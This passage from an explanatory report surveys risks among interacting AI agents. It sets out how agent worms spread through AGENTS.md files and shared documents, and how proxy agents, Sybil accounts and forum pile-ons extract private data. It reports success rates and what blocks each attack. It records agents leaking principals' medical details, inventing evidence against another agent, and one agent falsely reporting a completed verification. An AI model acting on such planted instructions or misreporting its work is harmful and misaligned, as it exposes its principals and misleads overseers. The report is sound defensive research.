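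Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied a related threat: ideas that spread from agent to agent through prompt files that persist between sessions. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). Warnings have been much less effective against a worm that rewrites an agent's standing instructions.

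### From Prompt Infection to AgentWorm

Research on agent worms began with small, purpose-built systems. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi released a study, formally published in 2025, of a worm that spread among email assistants. The assistants automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved it when they wrote new messages, so they could copy the malicious text into outgoing mail. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a later 2024 paper, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, as a demonstration that a malicious prompt can spread through direct messages between connected models.

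In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved the research to software that people actually use. (Microsoft's report mentions a worm named ClawWorm, apparently the same work under an earlier title.) They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private test network, where they could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. Their worm targets AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.

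An infection goes through three stages. First, an infected agent greets a newcomer in the channel and persuades it to add "setup" steps to its AGENTS.md, including a command to run at startup and a rule to pass the steps on. Second, when the newcomer restarts, OpenClaw loads the file and the agent runs the command. Third, when someone else writes in a shared channel, the agent follows the rule and offers the steps to others. The agent has little reason to question instructions that now come from its own file. In 90 tests of persistence, no agent had removed the instructions after five restarts.

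Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of delivering the steps: a link to a web page, a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and text written directly in the chat. They combined these with three harmful commands and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. The worm completed all three stages in 63 percent of trials, ranging from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. Skills worked most often, at 82 percent, compared with 55 percent for text and 51 percent for web pages. Even models that treated a stranger's message as suspicious often accepted a skill's setup instructions.

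Repeated attempts also helped the worm spread. An infected agent could approach its target up to three times, with up to eight exchanges each time. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent after all three. Limiting repeated approaches to the same agent would therefore lower both *p* and the number of messages.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, and those that used web pages averaged 4.1. When agents had to write out the instructions themselves, the average fell to 3.0, because each model reworded them slightly. Although rewording makes a worm harder for a filter to recognise, it gradually turned firm directives into vague suggestions that the next agent could ignore.

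Zhang and colleagues estimated *R* by multiplying the measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per round. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, because busy channels would bury some of its messages and people would notice others.

Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread among 40,000 agents. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every round, between 37 and 58 percent would still be infected at any time, depending on the model. They conclude that cleaning alone cannot contain such a worm. Their projection supports combining it with a strict rate limit, though, because the same cleaning ended the outbreak when there was one contact per round instead of five.

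### What stopped AgentWorm

On the four models used to test defences, the worm succeeded in 65 percent of trials with no added protection. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 percent. The most specific warning, which told the agent never to change its own files at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37 percent. Once the worm was in AGENTS.md, the warning and the malicious steps sat in the same file with equal authority, and the models often followed the more concrete of the two. The Anthropic and EPFL study tested a quite different attack, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that a warning that works against one worm can't be relied on to work against the next.

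Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped the harmful command every time, but 75 percent of the agents still saved the worm and 70 percent still passed it on. Zhang and colleagues compare these agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms. An operator who checked only for damage would conclude that they were uninfected.

Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose files disappear when the session ends, stopped the worm completely. The worm's changes never reached the real AGENTS.md, so the agent had no malicious instructions to load after a restart. OpenClaw already offered this setting, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on the code-sharing site GitHub had it turned on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but this result suggests that few people used the setting. A sandbox would probably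 not stop a worm like Microsoft's, which spread within minutes and didn't need to change any file.

Hermes Agent, a separate framework, shares OpenClaw's weakness. It scans new skills for suspicious commands and blocked the original versions of the worm. Reworded versions passed the scanner and succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91 percent for skills on OpenClaw. The scanner and other design differences made the attack harder.

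### Spread through shared documents

A worm can also spread between agents that never message one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates groups of people who each have a private assistant running on OpenClaw. The assistants have separate memories and no common channel, but their users exchange files. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report that contains hidden instructions. The assistant saves the instructions in its memory and later puts them into a planning document. When Alice shares the document with Bob, his assistant reads it and becomes infected too. The worm doesn't need permission to contact Bob's assistant, because Alice shares the file herself.

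The main version of the attack relies on the attacker's server. Infected assistants keep an instruction in memory to send each new document to this server, which inserts a fresh copy of the full instructions and returns the file. The text therefore doesn't degrade with repeated copying as it did in AgentWorm, and the attacker gets a copy of the document. However, blocking the server stops this version.

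The researchers placed one infected document in each of 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 assistants. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 38 percent of assistants adopted the attacker's goal, such as favouring a product or running a particular program. The figure was 47 percent for Kimi-K2.6, 85 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 98 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many of these goals were harmless. When the researchers used only goals that threatened security, the figure fell to 27 percent for Luna and 91 percent for DeepSeek.

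They also ran three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three infected documents. Between 60 and 100 percent of assistants became infected, depending on the model and the simulation, and the longest chains reached eight hops. Assistants infected early on spread the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. These figures are a better guide than the 4.2 projected for AgentWorm, because they come from counting infections in a simulated network rather than assuming a number of successful contacts. However, the network was artificial and designed so that every assistant was reachable.

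In these simulations, limited contact with infected documents slowed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. An assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal in 69 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, but most documents that clean assistants read were not infected, except with the most susceptible models. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, and the most active fifth caused 69 percent of the transmissions. In one run, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections.

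Limiting messages between agents has no effect when people pass on the infected documents, and quarantining an assistant leaves its infected documents in circulation. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Checking the most widely shared documents first would probably prevent more infections than checking the same number at random.

Another control is to check memories before an assistant saves them. An ordinary classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack, although it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The researchers had not optimised the attack to evade the check, so an attacker who knew about it might get past it.

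Without the server, the worm was much weaker. The researchers tested this version only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 21 percent of assistants became fully infected and 30 percent of runs reached a second hop. The worm usually failed because an infected assistant left the instructions out of its next document, which happened in 32 percent of documents at the first hop and about 65 percent at the second.

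| How the worm travels | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages, with each agent choosing the next | Six agents on Microsoft's platform, one described run | All six disclosed data and forwarded the message |
| Chat, with instructions saved in AGENTS.md | 2,250 trials with five models | 63% completed all three stages; 40% to 84% by model |
| Shared documents, with the attacker's server | 36 workflows, two runs each, with four models | 32% to 73% of assistants kept both the goal and the means of spreading it |
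| Shared documents, without a server | 30 workflows, two runs each, with one model | 21% of assistants kept both |

The percentages are not directly comparable. AgentWorm's figure is the chance that one determined approach succeeds, while the figures for shared documents are the share of a whole group affected by the end of a simulation. Some attacks were also prepared more extensively than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent to improve the attack's instructions for each model. This took 109 trial runs and less than 2 dollars of model calls for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about 199 dollars for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the expected cost. More resistant models make a worm more expensive to develop, but 199 dollars would not deter a thief who expected to reach many wallets.

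### Worms outside tests

There appears to be no documented case of an agent worm spreading outside a test. The closest recent report came from OpenAI, which disclosed on 25 September 2026 that it had found self-copying prompt injections while training its models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the injections had no effect outside simulated tool calls.

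*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes OpenAI's examples, which involved email, files and Slack. In the simplest, a hidden instruction made an assistant quote an entire email in its reply, so the reply carried the instruction to the next reader. In this training, OpenAI gave GPT-Red, an automated system it uses to attack its own models, the explicit goal of creating attacks that copy themselves. The finding therefore shows that an automated search can discover worms when that is its goal, but not that they arise by accident. OpenAI now trains new models on such attacks and expects this to make them more resistant.

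*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on the live platform Moltbook that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers, all within 72 hours. A prompt injection becomes a worm only if the agents that read it also pass it on, and the count doesn't show that any did.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that successful worms are rare, because an outbreak could be hard to recognise. Each agent's records would show a request from another agent, a reply and a forwarded message, all of which could be normal business. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares the records of many agents that may belong to different companies. If a platform has a single operator, it can log who sent what to whom, as Microsoft recommends. Documents that travel by email or on a memory stick leave no such shared record.

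## How private information leaks through other agents and public ledgers

An agent can give away its principal's secrets in a polite, apparently ordinary conversation. Microsoft Research demonstrated this on the same internal platform where its worm collected wallet data. A principal had trusted an agent called Bob with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker sought these details without contacting Bob or its principal, by sending one direct message to another agent, Charlie. The message said that Charlie was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's setup and report back.

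Charlie accepted this made-up role and reworded the curt instruction as friendly questions to Bob, asking what Bob's user hoped to do and whether anything had been difficult so far. Over five messages, Bob disclosed the medical and contact details, and Charlie passed them to the attacker.

Neither agent could detect the attack because each saw only half of it. Charlie received a request to help a colleague, which put none of its own principal's data at risk, and Bob then received an offer of help from a genuine agent. The attacker's name and wording never reached Bob because Charlie wrote a new message instead of forwarding the original. Blocking the attacker's account or scanning Bob's inbox for the attacker's text would therefore not have stopped the attack. Only someone with records of both conversations could have connected them.

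Microsoft recommends that agents require a stated reason before they act, but Charlie gave Bob a plausible one. Limiting what Bob may tell any other agent seems more promising, because Bob would not have to detect the attacker. A helper does not need to know which pharmacy someone uses. The limit would sometimes block necessary disclosures, though, since an agent that books appointments needs to reveal when its principal is free.

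Microsoft describes one such chain in detail but gives no success rate. It also saw the pattern elsewhere on the platform, where some agents gave the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages, in one case within seconds, and some passed fake security alerts on to their human principals. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of two particular agents, but we still know little about how often current models would fall for such an attack.

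### Moltbook's open database

The best-documented leak from a live agent platform came from an ordinary database misconfiguration. On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook launched, researchers at Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, rules that set who may read or change each record. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook had not set up these rules, so the key gave access to the whole database.

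Anyone could read 1.5 million Moltbook access tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account, along with about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Outsiders did not have to log in (Fortune, 2026). They could also edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post that thousands of agents would read. Moltbook closed the last known security hole about three hours after Wiz first contacted it, and Wiz does not report any misuse.

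A useful test for any leak is whether it would have happened if the agents had never interacted. Moltbook's tokens and email addresses would still have leaked, because the fault was in the website, whereas Microsoft's proxy attack required a second agent.

Some private conversations on Moltbook contained keys for OpenAI's services, which one agent had sent to another in plain text. When a fault in Moltbook's database exposed these conversations, it also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. The agents' habit of sharing credentials made the leak worse, but it is unclear how far they chose to do this, since people directed many of them and Wiz itself writes at one point that users shared the keys.

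### What a payment tells the companies that handle it

When an agent buys something through x402, the seller receives a description of the purchase, and so does the facilitator, a company that checks the signed payment and submits it to the blockchain. The public sees only the transfer on the ledger.

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) examines the description sent with an x402 payment, which gives the item's web address, a label for it, and a reason for the payment in readable text. The protocol does not restrict what this text contains or require anyone to delete it. If an agent pays for a page whose address ends in "records/john-smith/summary", both the seller and the facilitator that processes the payment learn whose records it wanted. A few facilitators receive much of this information, because the largest one on the Base blockchain handles about 64 percent of x402 payments there.

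Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details before the agent sends them, and tested it on 2,000 artificial records. It caught every email address, bank account number, card number and US social security number, and 97 percent of phone numbers, but only 55 percent of names. The filter recognises names partly from the surrounding sentence, which is missing when a name appears in a web address. A simpler version that only matched patterns caught no names.

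These figures measure only how well the filter works. Stantchev put personal details into about 36 percent of the records based on an estimate, and nobody appears to have measured how often they occur in real x402 traffic. Stantchev also warns that names could end up on a public ledger, but that warning looks overstated for x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the web exchange leaves no trace on the blockchain except the transfer itself, which looks like any other authorised transfer of the stablecoin USDC.

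### What the public can work out from the ledger

Even a bare transfer shows the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount and the time. Suppose an agent pays five cents to the same address at seven every morning and trades a certain token two minutes later. Anyone who finds that address in a public catalogue of services learns which data supplier the agent uses and when the agent works. After a few weeks, they may also see which kinds of data lead it to buy. They could then subscribe to the same supplier and anticipate the trade. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists the owner's intentions, portfolio and trading strategy among the things an agent's blockchain activity reveals.

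Sellers can also lose income. Allen and colleagues describe "freeloading", in which one smart contract pays an AI service to answer a question and another copies the published answer without paying.

Evidence from x402 suggests that a principal often can't hide by giving each agent its own wallet. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days. It grouped wallets that had received their first money from the same unusual source, often in identical amounts, or whose addresses shared an improbable pattern of characters. One operator, lnpay, had funded 337 wallets with exactly 40 or 50 dollars each, and all of them paid into the same central address. It took 112 wallets to account for half of all payments before the grouping, but only three operators after it.

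Ling and colleagues then looked for the operators' receiving addresses in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, where sellers list themselves under their own web domains. They attribute 68 percent of payments to named operators, but about 20 percentage points of that come from a burst in November 2025 that they identify only by its date. The share linked to a named company is therefore closer to half.

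Wallets funded from the same source do not necessarily have the same owner, because a company that provides wallets may fund thousands of customers' agents from one account. Most of the payments that Ling and colleagues grouped circulated among an operator's own wallets, in huge numbers and with little sign of concealment. A principal who made few payments and funded each wallet separately would be harder to trace than these operators.

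Public registries record which address owns which agent, so some of these links don't have to be inferred. *AgentValve* (2026) traces transfers between 9,163 owner addresses on Ethereum. Of the 1,055 owners left after filtering, 58 percent controlled more than one agent. The transfers only approximate agents' payments, because owners can also send money by hand. An address doesn't include a person's name, but a single payment to or from an account publicly tied to its owner can reveal one.

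### Trading ahead of a visible order

On many blockchains, a transaction waits in public view until the network adds it to a block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. During the wait, an observer can pay to have their own order processed first. In a sandwich attack, the observer buys just before the victim and sells just after.

The automated market maker from the earlier example holds 100,000 stablecoins and 1,000,000 tokens and keeps the product of the two constant. The agent submits an order to spend all 5,000 of its stablecoins. If no one traded ahead of it, it would receive 47,619 tokens at an average price of 10.5 cents. But an observer sees the order and trades first. The results below ignore fees.

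| Step | Stablecoins in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| The observer spends 5,000 | 105,000 | 952,381 | Observer: 47,619 tokens |
| The agent spends 5,000 | 110,000 | 909,091 | Agent: 43,290 tokens |
| The observer sells 47,619 tokens | 104,525 | 956,710 | Observer: 5,475 stablecoins |

The observer makes 475 dollars within seconds, and the agent ends up with 9 percent fewer tokens. The agent pays about 11.5 cents per token on average, which is under its principal's limit of 12 cents, so its instructions give it no reason to flag a problem.

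A buyer usually protects itself by stating in the order the fewest tokens it will accept. If the agent had insisted on 47,000, its order would have failed and the observer would have been left holding the tokens. But in *The CoinAlg Bind*, Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) use a game-theoretic model to show that an observer can get around this protection when an agent trades repeatedly. The observer threatens to keep making the agent's orders fail unless the agent sets its minimum low enough for the observer to profit. The agent can then lose less by accepting a small loss on each trade than by not trading.

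Hiding an order until the network confirms it helps only if nobody can guess the order. Fábrega and colleagues therefore define a trading algorithm's privacy by how well others can predict its trades, whether or not its code is public. An observer may be able to predict them just by querying the algorithm freely to see what it would do. An observer who knows which token the agent will buy can buy it first, and one who also knows the amount can choose the most profitable size for their own order. A language model's answers vary somewhat, but an observer who knows the likely trades can still profit on average. Agents that use an open-source framework, a popular model and public news are particularly exposed, because an observer can run a copy.

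Fábrega and colleagues simulated a trading algorithm that others could predict, using real prices from the exchange Uniswap from June 2024 to July 2025. The algorithm lost a significant part of its profits even with moderate defences. The simulated algorithm always forecast prices correctly, so ordinary agents' losses may differ in size.

Secrecy causes a different problem when many investors share one algorithm. Its developer or host knows what it will do and can trade ahead of it, at the investors' expense. In the simulations, even a very small leak let such an insider extract significant value. All seven AI-run investment funds that the researchers surveyed kept their algorithms private, though outsiders could see the funds' holdings and past trades.

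### Auditors and competitors read the same ledger

Ling and colleagues could investigate x402 only because its payments are public. That openness helps auditors, but it also lets a rival identify an agent's suppliers. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic trade-off, in which more privacy leaves less evidence for holding anyone accountable.

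A public ledger is a rather poor compromise between accountability and privacy. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues note that it proves a transfer took place but does not record why, or whether the user, the agent or the service was responsible. An auditor checking whether a payment was proper also needs the agent's instructions and the messages it received, which are mostly kept elsewhere. Yet the ledger makes the amounts and times of transfers public, and these may be all a competitor needs to copy a strategy.

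Gong takes the sensible middle position that evidence about payments need not be fully public, as long as the firm can reconstruct what happened and auditors can inspect it. Outsiders then cannot check the evidence themselves, which matters most when the firm is itself under suspicion. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a company buying routine data, but it is harder to accept for a fund that invests strangers' money.

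### What trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can do

A trusted execution environment is one of two technologies that can keep information private while still proving something about it. It is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program while preventing even the machine's owner from reading or changing it, and it can certify which program ran. According to Allen and colleagues, it can hide any combination of the user's request, the data, the program and the output. The technology already helps build nearly half of all Ethereum blocks. Its secrecy depends on the hardware withstanding attack, and Allen and colleagues attach "important provisos" to its protections.

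A zero-knowledge (ZK) proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to show that a payment was within its budget without disclosing the budget. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a proposed Ethereum standard that would let an agent prove that a reputable firm had audited it, without revealing its full identity. Allen and colleagues note that the industry often uses "ZK" for proofs that are merely short and may hide nothing, so buyers should check whether a product advertised as "ZK" hides information.

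Both technologies can show that a program ran correctly, but not that it did the right thing. If a prompt injection persuades an agent to pay a thief, the certificate will accurately show that the agent's program produced that payment. Neither technology would have protected Bob's principal, because Bob was allowed to read the medical details and sent them to Charlie itself.

Private payments can also leak information. *HFIPay* (2026) proposes giving each payment a fresh address so that observers cannot connect it to the recipient. According to its privacy analysis, however, the amount, type of asset, timing and source of the money can still act as a fingerprint. For example, an agent that pays exactly 3.17 dollars every Tuesday at noon is easy to follow even if the address changes each time. *Toward Web 4.0* also points out that when an agent states the result it wants and leaves the method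 to a specialised trader, that trader still sees the request.

Allen and colleagues see no complete technical solution for trading agents that run private code. Publishing the strategy invites theft and sandwich attacks, and hiding it gives insiders an advantage. They draw on Fábrega and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, so the two assessments are not independent. In conventional finance, the law lets a fund keep its strategy secret but punishes insiders who exploit it. Agents in decentralised finance usually operate outside those protections.

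The most developed technical proposal is a "randomizing wrapper", a public program that randomly changes the algorithm's trades before carrying them out. The wrapper and the algorithm would both run inside trusted hardware, so an insider who knew the strategy could not be sure of the final order, and investors could check that the changes really were random. But a trade altered enough to surprise an insider may also be worse. Allen and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish how much security the wrapper provides or how useful it would be in practice.

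## How agent communities amplify false claims

Agents can spread a false claim by voting and commenting, even if no one instructs them to pass it on. On many forums, votes determine which posts appear first. An agent that runs on a timer reads the top posts and writes a reply that fits them. If the top post accuses someone, the reply may well agree and add a detail. The next agent sees an accusation that appears to have support and may vote for it, which keeps the post at the top for others to read.

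Microsoft Research triggered this loop on the internal platform where it tested its worm. Without posting anything, the attacker manipulated one agent into falsely claiming on the public forum that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to vote for the post and add made-up support. More agents treated the claim as credible and joined in.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent the attacker had first manipulated wrote 108 of them, more than a third, while the others averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Agents with low scores lost access to tools, so a smear could limit what its target was able to do, and objecting to one carried some risk too.

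The first agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post, but the agent's reputation made the accusation more credible, and nothing on the forum could be traced to the attacker. Microsoft Research describes one such campaign, with no comparison thread that lacked the nudges, so it is hard to tell how far the claim would have spread on its own.

### Three accounts that vouched for one another

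A cautious agent might respond to a strange request by asking someone else about it. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker exploited this habit by registering three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only the ordinary sign-up. Security researchers call these Sybil identities, meaning accounts that look independent but are run by one party.

The attacker used three accounts to tell the victim about the same fictitious audit in different words. Each account named the other two as co-auditors who could confirm it, so a victim that tried to verify the audit was asking the attacker again.

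Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had really exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the platform's logs contained no sign of this.

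Other agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't report what share refused. The agents that complied looked for confirmation before acting, but they let the attacker choose who would provide it. Asking their own principal or the platform's operator would have been much safer.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between several sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a supplier failed to deliver at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and then a member of a trading community writes that the supplier did fail. If members who investigate report a failure 60 percent of the time when there was one and 20 percent of the time when there wasn't, such a report is three times as likely when the claim is true.

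Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this ratio for each independent report. Three members who investigated separately would give

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,

which is odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance that the supplier failed. If the second and third members merely copied the first, they would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true. Their ratio is 1, and the calculation becomes

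1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3,

or 25 percent. An agent that mistakes the copies for separate reports is therefore 75 percent sure of something that deserves only 25.

Most communities fall somewhere in between. If the later two members copy the first report half the time and otherwise investigate for themselves, each of their reports multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and the probability is about 37 percent. If all three accounts belong to an attacker who would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 10 percent, however many more accounts the attacker adds. This is why false accounts are such a problem for public registries of agents' reputations.

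Opinions from agents that share a model may not be independent, even if the agents don't copy each other's words. If 40 such agents agree about a post, their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

### How an honest mistake spreads

Agents can count one report several times even if none of them lies. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents treat one another's output as a premise, how repetition makes that output seem better supported, and how some agents store it unchecked and use it again later.

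Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how an error spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In each framework, they gave the first agent a single error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted the agents whose output repeated or depended on the notice without rejecting it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

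The researchers fitted a model in which each colleague who has adopted the error gets one chance per round, with probability β, to pass it on. An agent that reads *k* such colleagues adopts the error in that round with probability

1 − (1 − β)*ᵏ*.

In teams where every agent's messages went to all the others, β was 0.37. One colleague would therefore persuade an agent 37 percent of the time, and four would succeed 84 percent of the time. The formula treats the four as separate attempts, and it closely matched the observed spread. So the agents behaved roughly as if each repetition were a new reason to accept the notice, although they all traced back to one source.

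How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor hands out work and collects the results. An error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 16 percent of agents in CrewAI and 10 percent in LangGraph, because it had to get past the supervisor first.

Xie and colleagues also argue that groups become harder to correct over time, but their evidence is weak. They found 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when somebody intervened at step 2 and 3.9 rounds when somebody intervened at step 6. This measure includes the bad work done before the intervention, so it would rise even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

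The total spread in five frameworks also depended on the researchers putting the error in the first agent's own instructions. When they instead inserted a bare false claim through ordinary application inputs, it usually failed. Presenting the same kind of claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified raised the success rate to between 85 and 100 percent in five frameworks, and to between 32 and 52 percent in CrewAI. The agents evidently gave far too much weight to claims of authority that anyone could type.

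Other studies suggest that groups can correct mistakes as well as spread them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) put error-prone agents into teams with three structures. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in the best structure, where one agent directed two others that could consult each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two. When agents could challenge one another's work and an added inspector corrected messages, teams recovered from up to 96.4 percent of the errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had agents revise an answer one after another. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false statements fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, though factual consistency and quality also fell slightly.

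The most likely explanation for the difference is what the later agents could check. A model trained on a subject can often spot a factual error in someone else's draft, but its training can't show whether a data source moved last week. Most accusations on a forum are also about recent events that training doesn't cover, such as whether a particular agent asked strange questions yesterday. The better results for chains and inspectors therefore offer only modest reassurance about communities.

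### How often a majority changes a model's answer

Even when a model would answer correctly on its own, seeing others give a wrong answer can change its response. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the length of lines after actors unanimously gave a wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the actors about 32 percent of the time.

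The new study tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on nine sets of questions about line lengths, science and logic. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh session and showed it seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time on average. This average includes one small model that switched 40.8 percent of the time, and without it the average is about 11 percent. When the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, the average across all 12 fell to 6.7 percent.

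The models also responded to who was in the majority. When the researchers gave the participants group labels, such as Group Blue and Group Green, conformity averaged 16.7 percent if the majority belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 percent if it belonged to another. Labeling the majority as safety-certified systems raised conformity to as much as 23.5 percent. Any attacker can write such a label, and its effect may help explain why official-sounding names worked so well on Microsoft's platform.

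Dissent reduced conformity less in the models than it does in people. In Asch's work, one participant who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. For the models, a dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority had the safety label and a correct dissenter did not, conformity rose to 35.8 percent. Asking for reasoning removed most of the effects of group labels, but Soffer and colleagues cite another study in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority.

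These rates probably overstate how easily seven bare answers would sway a current model. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, all 12 models are well behind today's best, and the bigger ones gave way less often. But the seven participants each gave only a letter, once and without arguments, whereas agents on a forum give reasons and keep repeating them. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. They began almost evenly split, with confidence between 55 and 63 percent. After three rounds of discussing a weak explanation, they had settled on the wrong answer, and one agent had changed sides and was 80 percent sure. This is a single illustrative case, but it is more like a forum thread than a list of seven letters is.

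Real threads also mix right and wrong answers, and *CONCAT* (2026) notes that tests of conformity have mostly left this out. For an example outside tests, Soffer and colleagues point to an investigation of the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The agents involved called themselves "the swarm" and strongly pressured one another to follow the group's norms.

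### Agents that moderate or summarise a community

A moderator that misjudges a thread does more harm than an ordinary member who does so, because it can remove posts or people. Communities have long used simple bots as moderators. Reddit's Automoderator, an example given in *Botender* (2025), sends warnings and removes posts that break a community's rules. With a language model, moderators can write the rules in plain English and the model applies them to each case. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) calls this "policy-as-prompt" and concludes that writing prompts is not enough for a community to govern itself meaningfully.

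*Botender* is more optimistic and proposes that members design such agents together, so that outsiders or a few technical experts don't control them. This should help with rules that members find unfair, but it would do little about a false accusation, where the evidence is bad even if the rule is good.

Neither work measures how a moderating agent handles a pile-on, but the experiments on teams suggest that a misled moderator would be dangerous because its decision reaches everyone, much like that of a supervisor in CrewAI or LangGraph. A rule such as "suspend any agent that several members report" would let someone with three accounts suspend any agent they liked. It would be better for the moderating agent to examine the original evidence and record a judgement before reading the comments. Soffer and colleagues recommend the same order for groups of agents in general, and advise weighing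 evidence rather than credentials that anyone can claim.

Summaries are a less obvious risk. If a principal asks what the community thinks of a supplier, an agent might answer that 42 agents have discussed the supplier's suspicious behaviour. That could be accurate but badly misleading if it leaves out that one agent made the accusation, wrote a third of the comments and offered no evidence. Once an agent has saved only the shorter version in its memory, it may be unable to tell that the 42 agents were not independent.

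Tracking where each claim came from would address both problems. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits every message between agents into single claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It sends back those that contradict the confirmed claims and either checks the rest or marks them as unverified. The filter prevented the error from reaching the final result in at least 89 percent of runs.

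Such a filter has to read every message, which is feasible for a company that runs the whole team of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes this case from open environments, where agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. In open environments, as with worms, no single operator sees every message.

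### Whether agents on Moltbook influence one another

Moltbook, a live forum with a very large number of agents, offers a chance to see how agents affect one another outside tests. Researchers who measured influence there found surprisingly little. Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, writes that agents on the forum "blindly reinforced" misleading posts, but the article reports no measurements, and its source for this kind of swarm behaviour is a Forbes column from two days after the site's launch.

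In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar lists, then looked for influence in several ways.

To test the effect of votes, the researchers took each agent's posts ten at a time and compared the most and least popular with the next ten. If agents learned from votes, their new posts should have moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. On average they moved towards neither, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. To test the effect of conversation, they compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on another post with the 20 it made afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post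 it had commented on, and the results again resembled a random comparison.

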